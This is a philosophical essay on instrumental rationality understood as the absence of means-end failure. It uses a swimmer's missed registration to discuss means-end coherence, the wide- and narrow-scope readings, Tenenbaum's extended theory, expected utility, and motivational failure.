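# Instrumental Rationality as the Absence of Means-End Failure

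## Ends, means and what it is to be rational about them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person displays instrumental rationality "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". Almost every philosopher counts it as part of practical rationality, the rationality of what people intend and do, and some think it is the whole of it. Philosophers agree less about what instrumental rationality requires. On one view, it requires only that an agent not fail to take the means to its ends, whether or not those ends are good or the agent thinks they are.

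Suppose Anna intends to swim in a race tomorrow. She believes that she can compete only if she registers online today. The website works and she has a free afternoon. She continues to intend to race and to believe that she must register, but she does not register.

Anna's end, what she is set on bringing about, is to swim in the race. Registering is a means to it. Philosophers use "means" broadly, for whatever may help to bring an end about. Flicking a switch lights a room, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might spoil the school year. Registering helps by fulfilling a precondition. Anna's belief connects the means to the end, and it could guide her even if it were false.

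Her intention is more than a desire. She may also want to sleep late tomorrow, but she has settled on racing and not on sleeping late. Intending to race is also different from valuing the race, if valuing something means judging it good or worthwhile. Anna might think amateur racing rather silly but have agreed to swim because her club was a swimmer short. Something has still gone wrong with her by the end of the afternoon, and we can see this without having an opinion about whether the race is worthwhile.

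### Coherence and reasons

"Is Anna rational?" can mean "Do her attitudes and actions fit together?" or "Is she doing what she has reason to do?" Philosophers now often call fitting together "structural rationality" and responding well to reasons "substantive rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the contrast with a would-be medical student. Nobody can tell whether it is substantively rational for her to intend to go to medical school without knowing what information she has about her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, we can tell that her attitudes clash without knowing anything else about her.

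The two questions can have opposite answers. A woman who wants a gin and tonic, and intends to have one, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If her reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, yet her intention to do so coheres with her other attitudes. Similarly, a madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a certain button is the only way, is coherent if he intends to press it. But anyone who thinks that reasons come from what is valuable, and not from what people happen to want, will deny that he ought to.

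Coherence also varies in scope. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to smoke. When he forms the intention to light up, it coheres with his intention to smoke, but his attitudes as a whole may still be incoherent.

Much of the interest in separating coherence from reasons comes from an argument about murder. Suppose that Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use a cleaver, Jo is irrational. If this were because Jo was ignoring a reason supplied by the murderous intention, people could give themselves reasons to do terrible things merely by deciding on terrible ends. Stephen Darwall, whose *Impartial Reason* (1983) is the source of the example, rejected this explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy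 reconstructs his reply, Jo violates a requirement of coherence, and nothing follows about what Jo has reason to do.

Some philosophers reduce coherence to reasons, arguing that attitudes are incoherent when the combination guarantees that at least one of them goes against the agent's reasons. But many ends are optional. Anna's reasons may permit her to race without requiring it, in which case they also permit her to skip the registration. Her intention to race, her belief about registering and her lack of any intention to register may then each be consistent with her reasons, yet the combination still looks irrational. Defenders of the reduction have replies, for instance that forming an intention can itself alter one's reasons, or that holding on to intentions one will not carry out is wasteful. Still, cases like Anna's at least make it natural to locate the fault in the relation between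 her attitudes.

### Rationality about means and rationality about ends

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Their subject is whether a superintelligent AI would have to keep its goals, but the distinction applies to anyone. The madman at his button is fully means-rational, but he lacks ends-rationality if there is no reason in favor of nuclear war.

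Reasons bear on means as well as ends, so the distinction between means and ends does not match the distinction between coherence and reasons. Joseph Raz holds that a person with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out one of the plans that would facilitate it. On such a principle, the case for the means depends on the case for the end, and even then the means can be objectionable in themselves. If there is reason to improve a college's policy, and the only way to do it is to kill the old don who vetoes every change, many people will deny that this gives anybody any reason to kill him. Coherence is the narrower issue of whether a person's attitudes fit together. A colleague has attitudes that clash if she intends to change the policy, believes that to do so she must intend to kill the don, and does not intend to kill him. One very good way for her to end the clash is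 to give up on changing the policy.

The idea that reason cannot be used to assess ends is at least as old as Hume. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reasoning about the world discovers causes and effects, and that these discoveries cannot move a person who is indifferent to both. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Hume also argued that passions, including desires and aversions, do not represent anything and so cannot be false. He concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that are insufficient for the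 end, but he held that in these cases it is, strictly speaking, the judgment that is unreasonable.

Anna makes neither mistake. Her beliefs are true, but she does not act on them. Hume's two headings therefore give no grounds for calling her unreasonable, and some of his interpreters conclude that he recognised no norm of instrumental rationality. People who criticise Anna without judging whether her race is worthwhile agree with Hume about ends, but they add a requirement about means that he may well have rejected.

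In sociology, Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* distinguishes four types of social action. In instrumentally rational action (*zweckrational*), a person uses her expectations about things and other people as means to her own ends. In value-rational action (*wertrational*), she acts from a conscious belief in the absolute value of some form of conduct, whatever its prospects of success. Weber's examples include people who do what duty, honour or a religious call seems to them to require. The other two types are action from emotion and action from habit. The labels can mislead, because Weber's instrumentally rational person weighs her ends as well as her means, which is more than means-rationality requires. A value-rational person can also fail to take the means to her end. Someone who follows a religious call may need to arrange a journey and fail to do so, just as Anna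 fails to register.

### The failure-based definition and a rival

Under the definition studied here, an agent is instrumentally rational if and only if it is free of means-end failure, whatever it values. An agent has a means-end failure when it has an end but fails to take, or to intend, the means that, given its beliefs, the end calls for.

This failure-based definition treats rationality as a matter of coherence, and it covers only means-rationality. Because the agent's own beliefs determine which means count, the woman with the petrol commits no means-end failure when she pours it. The agent also need not achieve her end. If Anna registers and the organisers then cancel the race, she has not failed in the relevant sense. The standard only rules out a fault and gives no extra credit for ingenuity or luck.

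Another definition of instrumental rationality is common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky (2009) defined it as "systematically achieving your values". He described this as the art of choosing actions that lead to outcomes higher in one's preferences, and sometimes called it "winning". These values need not be selfish, since they include everything a person cares about, including other people. He took the exact standard from decision theory, in which a rational agent maximises the expected value of a coherent utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. He conceded that nobody can carry out the full calculation in most real situations.

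If we change Anna's story, she can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose she does not care about racing but cares a great deal about her sister, who is in town only tomorrow morning. Out of habit, she still intends to swim the race, without having considered what she would miss. If she registers and swims, she commits no means-end failure, so she is instrumentally rational on the failure-based definition. On Yudkowsky's definition she has done badly, because she has spent the morning on something she does not care about and missed seeing her sister. Suppose instead that she leaves the form unfilled, still intending to race, and ends up having breakfast with her sister. She has then committed a means-end failure, but the result serves her values better. One lucky lapse is not *systematic* achievement, but Anna might neglect her paperwork regularly, and only for things she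 does not care about. Her lapses would then serve her values quite reliably, though each would still be a means-end failure.

The size of the gap depends on what "values" covers. If Anna's values are whatever she is set on bringing about, the sister case no longer shows a gap, because the race is then among her values. Usage on the forum varies. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality* describes a rational agent as one that acts to maximise its chances of achieving "whatever goals it has", which sounds much closer to the failure-based view. Even then, maximising one's chances is a more demanding standard than not failing to take the means that one believes the end calls for.

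Yudkowsky used "rational" for desirable patterns of thought, and he advised people who disagreed about the word's meaning to use more specific language. A definition that mentions values is probably more useful to someone who wants advice on how to live, but a theorist may want a standard that applies to agents whose ends are bad, odd or unknown.

Bad ends are the simplest case. People who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that someone is incoherent if she intends the end but not the means she thinks necessary for it. They can say that Jo's attitudes clash without suggesting that Jo should fetch the cleaver.

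The failure-based definition helps us understand agents with odd ends. Weber observed that the further other people's ultimate values lie from our own, the harder it is to enter into them imaginatively, and that sometimes we must simply accept them as given. We can often still follow the choice of means. He recommended that a historian of a military campaign first work out what a rational course would have been, given the participants' ends and full knowledge of the circumstances, and then explain departures from it by factors such as misinformation, strategic error and temperament. The historian needs to know what the generals were trying to do, but need not share their enthusiasm for it or establish that they had any. However, Weber's standard assumes full knowledge, while the failure-based definition takes the agent's beliefs as they are. A general who blunders because his scouts misled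 him therefore departs from Weber's rational course without committing a means-end failure.

Unknown ends matter most in the debate about advanced AI. Southan, discussing the timing paper with readers on LessWrong, defined a goal as some end that an agent intends to bring about. Southan kept the definition broad because we do not know what a superintelligence will be like, and so should not assume that it will care about things in a human way. One reader objected that this makes goals too shallow. The reader worried about systems that want something as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and thought that a definition that also covers weaker attachments risks missing what makes such systems dangerous. The objection is a reasonable one about which machines to fear, but it is less damaging to a definition of instrumental rationality, which has to cover both weak and strong attachments.

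A theorist who adopts the failure-based definition still has several questions to settle, starting with which failures count. Anna might misread the deadline, or she might correctly conclude that she must register now but, through some breakdown, never form the intention. An observer who knows only that she did not register also needs a way to tell whether she failed to pursue her end or never had racing as an end. It is unclear whether the definition should apply to an end she has never judged at all. If she places no value on the race, the theorist has to explain why neglecting the means to it is a fault rather than good luck. She can also escape the charge of failure by dropping the race at noon, which may seem too easy. The same questions arise for machines, both when an engineer has fixed the end in advance and when nobody can say with confidence what the system's ends are.

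## What counts as a means-end failure

Anna intends to race, believes that she must register, and does not intend to register. Philosophers call the rule that she breaks means-end coherence. On the formulation that Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, treats as the usual one, rationality requires that if one intends to X, and believes that one will X only if one intends to Y, then one intends to Y. The swimming race is his example. If we write I for "Anna intends to", B for "Anna believes that" and R for "rationality requires that", her case looks like this:

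R [ (I(race) and B(race only if I(register))) → I(register) ]

The arrow means "if ... then". This kind of conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so Anna breaks the rule only while she intends to race, has the belief about registering, and lacks the intention to register.

She can stop breaking it by intending to register, giving up the race, or giving up the belief, perhaps by persuading herself that the organisers will let her swim anyway.

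The belief in the formula is slightly odd because it concerns what Anna must *intend*, not just what she must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the belief takes this form with the case of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes she cannot do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she may think the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it. But she presumably believes the tooth will not come out unless she intends to use her instruments, so she would be incoherent if she did not intend to use them.

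Whether someone is incoherent also depends on timing. A new doctoral student who believes she will eventually have to submit some paperwork can coherently lack the intention to submit it, if she trusts herself to form one when the time comes. People also need a little time to bring their attitudes into line, but Anna has no such excuse if she has had all afternoon and registration closes in five minutes. Restrictions like these led Joseph Raz to remark that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

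The formula is narrower in one respect than the failure-based definition, which covers failing to *take* the means as well as failing to intend them. Suppose Anna intends to register but stays on the sofa until the deadline passes. Her attitudes satisfied the formula all afternoon, but she didn't take the means to her end, and under the definition that is a failure whatever the cause.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

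In the formula above, R stands outside the brackets, so what rationality requires is the whole conditional. This is the wide-scope reading. On the narrow-scope reading, R applies only to the last part:

(I(race) and B(race only if I(register))) → R [ I(register) ]

On the narrow reading, if Anna intends to race and has the means-end belief, rationality requires her to intend to register. This doesn't follow on the wide reading, because inferring "rationality requires that Q" from "rationality requires that if P then Q" and "P" would take an extra principle that philosophers widely reject.

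The difference seems harmless in Anna's case, but it matters more when the end is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. On the wide reading, he can also meet the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power or by revising his belief. Anyone who thinks we ought to do what rationality requires will find the narrow result hard to accept.

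Jo wants to commit a violent murder but does not intend to use a cleaver. Darwall explained what is wrong with her by appealing to a requirement to intend the means to one's ends, an early version of a requirement that implies nothing about reasons. He classed it as a principle of "relative rationality", a notion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as roughly equivalent to what philosophers now call structural rationality. He took a similar view of the principles of decision theory, which tell an agent to maximise utility by her own probabilities and preferences. Jo could therefore intend to use the cleaver and satisfy every principle of relative rationality, yet have no reason to use it or to commit the murder.

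The encyclopedia also counts Darwall among the first writers to understand such requirements as wide in scope. That reading fits the idea that the requirements ban a combination of attitudes, because such a ban leaves open which attitude to give up.

Some philosophers object that the wide reading allows too many ways to satisfy the requirement. Just before registration closes, Anna could fill in the form, decide not to race, or notice that she is not going to register and for that reason stop believing that she has to. All three responses satisfy the wide-scope requirement, but the third is surely worse than the others. According to the race website, swimmers still have to register, and her lack of an intention to register is no evidence against that.

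This is the symmetry objection, which Mark Schroeder, Niko Kolodny and others have pressed. A further part of the objection is that if Anna gives up the race, she seems to have escaped the requirement rather than complied with it. The narrow reading fits both intuitions, because it counts only the intention to register as compliance, while the other changes make the requirement inapplicable.

Defenders of the wide reading, including Jonathan Way, Brunero and John Broome, reply that the coherence requirement need not explain everything that can go wrong when a person restores coherence. They hold that separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which others. One of these rules forbids Anna to change her mind about the registration rules on the grounds that she does not intend to register. Kolodny disagrees because he thinks coherence requirements should themselves reflect which attitudes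 it is rational to base on which others.

The reply is persuasive about beliefs. People also drop well-supported beliefs for convenience in cases that have nothing to do with means and ends, so we need a rule against doing this anyway. The complaint about giving up the race is harder to assess but less pressing, because someone who cannot be bothered to register and so decides not to race has done nothing obviously irrational.

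The failure-based definition does not have to settle the dispute, because at any single moment Anna violates the wide-scope requirement exactly when she violates the narrow-scope one. If she drops the race, the two sides disagree about whether she has complied with the requirement or escaped it, but either way she is free of means-end failure. She is also free of it if she talks herself out of the belief, which is a less comfortable result. Something does seem wrong with her in that case, but if so, it is a fault in how she handles evidence, which the definition does not count.

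### Necessary and sufficient means

Anna believes that registering is necessary. The formula should not be extended to every means that an agent believes to be sufficient, because many ends can be achieved in several ways. Brunero gives the example of a donor who can give to a charity either by posting a cheque or by putting cash in its collection box. If she intends to post the cheque and does not intend to use the box, she is not being irrational.

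A more plausible rule is that one should take *some* sufficient means. Sergio Tenenbaum defends a rule of this kind in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), as part of what he calls the extended theory of instrumental rationality. Unlike most discussions of means-end coherence, which begin with intentions, his theory begins with intentional action, so the standard for an agent comes from the ends she is actually pursuing.

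The theory contains two principles of reasoning. Under the first, if pursuing B₁ to Bₙ together would be a sufficient means to A, an agent who is pursuing A can reason from that pursuit to pursuing any one of the Bs, as long as she also pursues the rest. The second is similar but covers means that merely contribute to A. Tenenbaum adds a principle of coherence for conflicting ends. When a rational agent realises that she cannot achieve all her ends, she abandons at least one from the smallest group that cannot be achieved together. If Anna discovers that a football match she means to watch clashes with her race, she will give up one or the other. Tenenbaum holds that no further basic principles govern instrumental rationality. He also holds that an agent is irrational, at the very least, if she knowingly takes no sufficient means to an end she is pursuing, a test the donor passes when she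 posts her cheque.

Brunero objects that a theory based on action applies too late. Suppose Anna has decided to race but has done nothing about it yet, such as packing her swimming things or looking up the way to the pool. She is not yet *pursuing* anything in the ordinary sense of the word. But if registration is about to close and she does not intend to register, she is already at fault.

Tenenbaum anticipated this objection. He points out that an action can have gaps, since a man is still baking a cake while he checks on the cat, and suggests that an action might also begin with a gap. Anna would then start pursuing the race when she forms the intention, even though the active parts come later. Brunero replies that if Anna never does anything towards racing, there is no extended action for the gap to belong to. He suggests that Tenenbaum should let intentions about the future set the standard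 alongside intentional actions.

In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, his response to critics, Tenenbaum (2023) points out that Anna may have begun earlier than we think. If she has turned down a party because of the race, she has already taken a means to it. If she has done nothing because of her intention, he is somewhat inclined to call her incoherent, but suspects that the incoherence may lie in her beliefs. If intending to race involves believing that she will race, her lack of any intention to register is hard to reconcile with that belief. To support this diagnosis, he describes a climber who intends to reach the top of Everest without believing that she will succeed. She believes that she needs very expensive equipment, but buys the budget version and hopes that she is wrong. The climber's attitudes seem coherent, although she does not intend what she believes to be a necessary means.

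One could reply that the climber aims to reach the top but does not, strictly speaking, intend to. The encyclopedia suggests saying the same of someone who believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, refuses to steal it, and sets off by bicycle on the small chance of making it. This reply protects the formula, which concerns intentions. It helps less with a definition that concerns *ends*, because a climber halfway up Everest is plainly set on reaching the top. To avoid attributing a means-end failure to her, the definition should count a means as necessary only when the agent has ruled out succeeding without it. On the other point at issue, the failure-based definition is in line with Brunero's view. It covers failures to intend as well as failures to act, so it applies to Anna from the moment she is set on racing.

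Brunero also objects to the rule about sufficient means. In his example, Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants to appoint a logician and needs the dean to approve the post. She is sure that blackmail would secure the approval, but it is against her moral principles. Instead she lobbies the dean's advisers and prepares a detailed request, though she isn't sure this will be enough. She knowingly rejects the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she does not seem irrational. Means-end coherence gives the right result here, because Patty does not believe that blackmail is necessary. If she did, she would have to give up the hire, give up her moral objection, or stop believing that blackmail was necessary.

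Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end is really *trying* to get a hire. Lobbying is sufficient for trying, so she does take a sufficient means to her end. He compares her to a runner who is going as fast as she can and learns that she can guarantee victory only by killing the competition. If winning were the runner's end, she would have to kill them or give up. It is more natural to say that her end is trying to win.

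Brunero thinks that this misdescribes Patty's reasoning, since she would say that she wants a hire, not an attempt at one. He also worries about how the view handles conflicting ends. Patty cannot get a hire and stay off the hiring committee, because the chair automatically joins it, but she might be able to try for both. Tenenbaum considers some freedom to try for incompatible ends an advantage. In Michael Bratman's video game example, a player wins by hitting either of two targets, but the game shuts down if she is about to hit both. A player who is unlikely to hit either can sensibly try for each. Tenenbaum thinks Patty's case is different because she can try to stay off the committee only by trying to prevent the hire, and nobody can coherently try to get a hire and try not to get one.

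A variation on the case is harder. Suppose the mathematics department has offered Patty one of its posts, and she only has to walk over and collect the paperwork. She refuses to go because she has an intense phobia of the mathematics building, and lobbies the dean's advisers instead. If unwillingness to take a sufficient means is enough to turn her end into trying, this Patty is as rational as the principled one. Brunero thinks she is clearly irrational, and that the two differ in the quality of their reasons for refusing.

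Tenenbaum responds that we need to know more about the phobia. If it deprives Patty of control, he hesitates to call her either rational or irrational. If it gives her the false belief that the building is dangerous, she is irrational, but not instrumentally so. If it makes the visit so unpleasant that she adopts avoiding the building as an end, her conduct may be perfectly rational. He concedes that a version in which she acts against her own better judgement is harder for his theory.

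Theorists who want to avoid judging the worth of an agent's ends should be wary of Brunero's solution. It requires us to judge whether moral principle is a better reason than fear for refusing a means, and the failure-based definition was meant to avoid such judgements. If the definition counts only failures involving necessary means, neither Patty counts as instrumentally irrational, since each thinks her lobbying might work. Some readers will find this too lenient on the phobic Patty, but it doesn't require us to judge her values.

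### Likelier and less likely means

Often an agent knows of no sufficient means and has to choose between uncertain ones. Decision theory provides a graded standard for these choices, which is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that the race website breaks down. Anna can still register by telephoning the club or by sending an email. Each would take up the rest of the time before the deadline, so she cannot do both, and each is equally tedious. She thinks that a telephone call has a 0.9 chance of getting her into the race and that an email has a 0.6 chance. If racing is worth 100 to her, and the effort costs 10 on the same scale, the expected utilities are:

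Telephone: (0.9 × 100) − 10 = 80

Email: (0.6 × 100) − 10 = 50

Anna sends the email. She has violated the requirement to maximise expected utility, because telephoning was equally costly and better by 30. But she has not violated means-end coherence. She believes that she will race only if she intends to email or telephone, and she intends to email. Since the email may well work, she does not believe that racing requires her to intend to telephone.

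Tenenbaum's rule about sufficient means does not cover Anna's case, because she knows of no sufficient means. Tenenbaum considers two ways to adapt it. "Take the means most likely to succeed" is wrong as a general rule, because those means may damage the agent's other ends. "Take something that might succeed" is far too weak, because a man who wants a house would satisfy it by talking to a rich person who, for all he knows, might buy him one.

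Tenenbaum prefers to say that trying to do something brings its own ranking of means, in which those more likely to succeed rank higher, and that other ends may compete with this ranking. In Anna's case, nothing competes with telephoning. He says that a buyer who can get an excellent car for the price of a pretty good one must take the excellent one if none of his other ends suffers. By the same reasoning, Anna should telephone. His theory therefore seems to agree with expected utility theory about Anna, without needing a figure for how much she cares about the race.

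If one option is more burdensome than the other, we do need to know the value of the race. Suppose the telephone call is more tedious than the email. The call is still the better choice as long as its extra burden is less than 0.3 times the value of the race, or less than 30 if the race is worth 100. We therefore can't tell whether Anna has chosen badly just from knowing that racing is one of her ends.

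Maximisation can also be the more lenient standard. Suppose the race is worth only 10 to her, and telephoning and emailing each again reduce her utility by 10. Telephoning then has an expected utility of −1 and emailing has one of −4, so she does best to do neither, which has an expected utility of 0. But if she still intends to race, believes she will race only if she intends to telephone or email, and intends neither, she violates means-end coherence. A maximiser can criticise her for still intending to race, but not for failing to telephone.

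"No means-end failure" can therefore refer to several standards. The failure-based definition concerns the means that an end *calls for* by the agent's own beliefs. These could be only the means she thinks necessary, some means she thinks sufficient, or the best means by her own probabilities and values. For a minimal definition, it is safest to include only necessary means, because this requires the least information about the agent and philosophers largely agree that people who fail by this standard violate some requirement. A theorist who wants to say that Anna failed over the email needs to adopt a stronger standard openly.

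An agent can also fail over a period of time without failing at any particular moment. In The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum describes a baker who takes a break from making a cake to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening will never ruin the cake, and at each moment he would rather keep listening. But if he always acts on this preference, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that the baker is rational if he stops listening at any of a range of acceptable points, and irrational over the whole period if he never stops, even though each momentary choice was permissible.

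Tenenbaum argues against decision theory with a related puzzle from Warren Quinn. A scientist offers a woman $100,000 for each step up on a device that gives her permanent electric shocks. She can hardly tell neighbouring settings apart, but the highest ones are agony. According to Tenenbaum, decision theory implies that there is a last setting at which she may rationally stop. He finds this implausible, because someone who already had that much pain from a bad back could surely accept a single offer of $100,000 for an increase she would not notice. A decision theorist may insist that such a setting exists even if nobody can find it. But if Tenenbaum is right, maximisation is too demanding a standard for ends as vague as a decent cake or a fairly painless life.

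### An agent with no ends

If instrumental rationality were simply the absence of means-end failure, a stone would be perfectly instrumentally rational. A stone intends nothing, so it never intends an end without intending the means. The conditional in the wide-scope formula is therefore trivially true of it, and the narrow-scope requirement never applies. The stone also pursues nothing, so it cannot fall short of Tenenbaum's principles, and it has no preferences it could fail to maximise.

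The failure-based definition concerns agents, so it does not apply to a stone, but this answer requires some explanation of what an agent is. Christine Korsgaard and others have argued that a genuine requirement of rationality must leave room for violation, which suggests restricting the definition to things capable of means-end failure. This restriction would exclude the stone, but it would also exclude a being that had ends and could not help taking the means to them, which seems to be a very good example of instrumental rationality.

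It is better to require the agent to have a *capacity* for having ends and for taking means because of them. The stone lacks this capacity, while Anna has it even when she is idle, and so does the being that cannot fail. If we instead required the agent to have at least one end, Anna would stop being instrumentally rational whenever she was idle and had no end, which seems odd.

The capacity is still not enough to make someone a rational person in the everyday sense. Suppose Anna and Ben currently have no ends. When Anna has an end, she nearly always takes the means to it, while Ben hardly ever does, though he is capable of it. Neither is failing now. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) distinguishes theories of rational conduct from theories of the rational person, and argues that philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Some begin with an aim, such as making one's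 life go as well as possible, and assess both acts and dispositions by how well they serve it. Others begin with an ideal of the rational person and count an act as rational if it is related in the right way to that person's principles or motives. On either approach, we can distinguish Anna from Ben by their dispositions. If "instrumentally rational" is to describe a lasting trait, then, the definition should also require a disposition to take the means to whatever ends one comes to have. This adds a positive requirement, but the agent need not value any of those ends.

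Even a person with this disposition may be severely limited. Tenenbaum holds his pen in an unusual way and cannot write legibly with a fountain pen, but as long as he avoids fountain pens, his writing is as good as anyone's. He thinks cowardice can be like this. A coward who gives up every pursuit as soon as it seems dangerous may never fail to take the means to an end she still has. In Tenenbaum's terms, she has an instrumental vice because there are many ends she cannot pursue, but she may never have acted irrationally.

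## Reasoning errors and mental malfunction

The case of the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin comes from Bernard Williams's paper "Internal and External Reasons". The drinker fails to achieve his end, just as Anna does when she doesn't register, but the failure-based definition counts only Anna's case as a means-end failure.

The man and Anna go wrong at different stages. An agent starts with an end and some beliefs, concludes that she must take a certain means, intends to take it, tries to take it, and succeeds if nothing outside her gets in the way. The man starts with false beliefs but the later steps work properly, while Anna reaches the right conclusion but doesn't form the intention to act on it.

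The definition is too broad about the last part of this process. If a power cut hits Anna's street while she is filling in the form, she has an end and does not take the means to it, but nobody would call her irrational. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, similarly points out that people who drop things or mix up left and right are worse at achieving their ends, but are not instrumentally irrational for that reason. "Failing to take the means" should therefore mean failing to *try* to take them when one could have tried. The amended definition classifies Anna's possible mishaps as follows.

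| What goes wrong | Example | Means-end failure? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Anna thinks that registration closes next week | No | By her beliefs, the race does not yet call for registering |
| Ignorance | She has never heard that swimmers must register | No | She has no belief that connects registering with racing |
| Invalid inference | She knows the rules but miscounts the days | Not on the minimal version | She never concludes that she must register now |
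| Forgetting | She means to register after lunch, and it slips her mind | Yes, if she still has the end and the belief | She could have tried and did not |
| Distraction | She opens the website, then reads the news until registration closes | Yes, once it is too late | A short delay is harmless, but she let the last chance go |
| Weakness of will | She knows she must get up and register, but the sofa is comfortable | Yes | She has the end, the belief and the opportunity |
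| Compulsion | She keeps going back to check the stove and never reaches her laptop | Yes, if the urge stops her from trying | Her end and belief do not lead her to act |
| Depression | She still intends to race but cannot get herself to start the form | Yes, if the end and the belief survive | Her end and belief do not lead her to act |
| Bad luck | The power fails while she is typing | No | She tried |

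### Mistakes about the means

False beliefs excuse the petrol drinker, but they can also create means-end failures. Suppose the bottle of petrol is the only bottle in the house. The man believes that he will have his gin and tonic only if he opens it. He still intends to have the drink, but he never fetches the bottle. This is a means-end failure, even though it saves him from drinking petrol.

The definition is very lenient towards people with poor beliefs about means. Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, suggests that doctors before modern medicine cared a great deal about curing their patients but did not care enough whether their treatments worked to give the question much attention. He also describes a recent practice of injecting medical cement into fractured bones. After two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, spine surgeons at a conference insisted that they had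 seen it relieve pain in patient after patient. Under the definition, a surgeon who injects the cement believing that it works commits no means-end failure.

Millgram would probably regard this as a defect in the definition. He imagines a man who always adds seven and five to get eleven but carries digits correctly in longer sums. Nobody needs a theory of this man's private arithmetic, and Millgram thinks we have no more need for a theory of "motivating reasons", the considerations that people actually act on, however mistaken.

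The failure-based definition does not imply that the surgeon's belief gives him any reason to use cement, only that his mistake differs from Anna's. He needs better evidence about cement, whereas Anna already knows what she has to do, so more evidence about registration would not help her. Some careless people also fail by this definition. If the surgeon believes that he will not help his patients unless he checks his results, but never tries to check them, he fails in the same way as Anna. Raz's standard is stricter, since he thinks people can be irrational for not realising what they have reason to do, at least when they could have known.

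Invalid inferences are harder to classify. Suppose Anna knows that a race starts at nine on Sunday morning and that registration closes 48 hours earlier. She miscounts, concludes that she has until nine on Saturday morning, and plans to register on Friday evening. Her premises are true, and they imply that registration closes at nine on Friday morning. She believes both her premises and her conclusion, so it is unclear which deadline determines the means she must take "by her own beliefs".

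In deciding which means an end calls for, it is better to count only the conclusions that the agent has actually drawn, not everything that follows from her beliefs. Otherwise, a chess player who knows the rules and intends to win would commit a means-end failure whenever she overlooked a forced win, however long and difficult, because the rules and the position imply that it is there. On this view, Anna's miscounting is a reasoning error and not a means-end failure.

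The drawback is that someone who constantly makes elementary mistakes about means could satisfy the definition and still be hopeless at getting anything done. A theorist who finds this unacceptable can add a clause against reasoning errors the agent can avoid. She will then have to say which errors each agent can avoid, and the standard will be stricter for agents who reason well than for those who reason poorly.

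### Lapses and delays

Whether forgetting counts as a means-end failure depends on what Anna forgets and how thoroughly. If she forgets that swimmers have to register, she no longer has the belief, and her case is one of ignorance. If she forgets the race so thoroughly that she would be surprised to hear of it, she arguably no longer has the end. More often, forgetting something means that it does not come to mind when needed. In that case, Anna would say "Of course!" if anyone mentioned the form. She still has the end and the belief, but they fail to make her act.

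The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows she tends to go on "autopilot" while riding. If she rides straight past, her lapse is a means-end failure, though a trivial one. Calling it irrational may seem harsh, since it looks a little like dropping a glass. But Raz counts the ability to come to a conclusion and stick to it among our rational capacities. Keeping an intention in force until it is time to act on it seems to belong with these capacities, unlike a firm grip.

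An agent might not notice such a failure. Anna might believe she has settled on registering when she has only thought about it. Her attitudes would then be incoherent even though they seemed fine to her.

Delay causes more trouble for the definition. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), a reply to critics, Raz describes a smoker whose goal is to quit. After trying to smoke one cigarette fewer each day, and then only on certain occasions, he now believes that the only way is to stop altogether. He has not yet formed the intention to do so because he is still working up his nerve. Raz says this man is not irrational, or not yet, since building up one's resolve can be useful or even essential.

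The smoker commits no means-end failure as long as he does not believe that he must form the intention *now*. But Raz doubts that there is always a definite moment when a delay becomes irrational. Anna has a deadline, so her distraction has become a failure by the time registration closes. If the smoker, who has no deadline, is still working up his nerve in ten years, he has surely failed, but there may be no particular day when he began to fail.

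### Korsgaard on blocked motivation

On one reading of Hume, weakness of will about means cannot occur. If Anna stays on the sofa, either she does not want to race or she wants something else more. Korsgaard (1986) argued in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* that this reading leaves out a familiar possibility. People sometimes have an end and know of means that are obviously sufficient and readily available, yet fail to choose them. Korsgaard called this "true irrationality".

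To support the claim, she imagined a being that can work out what would bring about its ends but is not motivated by the answer. Such a being seems possible, so taking the means to one's ends must require more than reasoning correctly about causes. Motivation must also transfer from the end to the means, and rage, grief, depression and physical or mental illness can all prevent this.

In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell explains the larger argument that this is part of. Many philosophers think that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it can motivate her. Korsgaard agreed, but added that it need only be able to motivate her *insofar as she is rational*. So if a supposed reason doesn't motivate someone, the fault may lie with her and not with the reason. Korsgaard wanted to use this point to defend reasons that do not depend on desires, but it also applies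 to someone who merely fails to take the means to something she wants.

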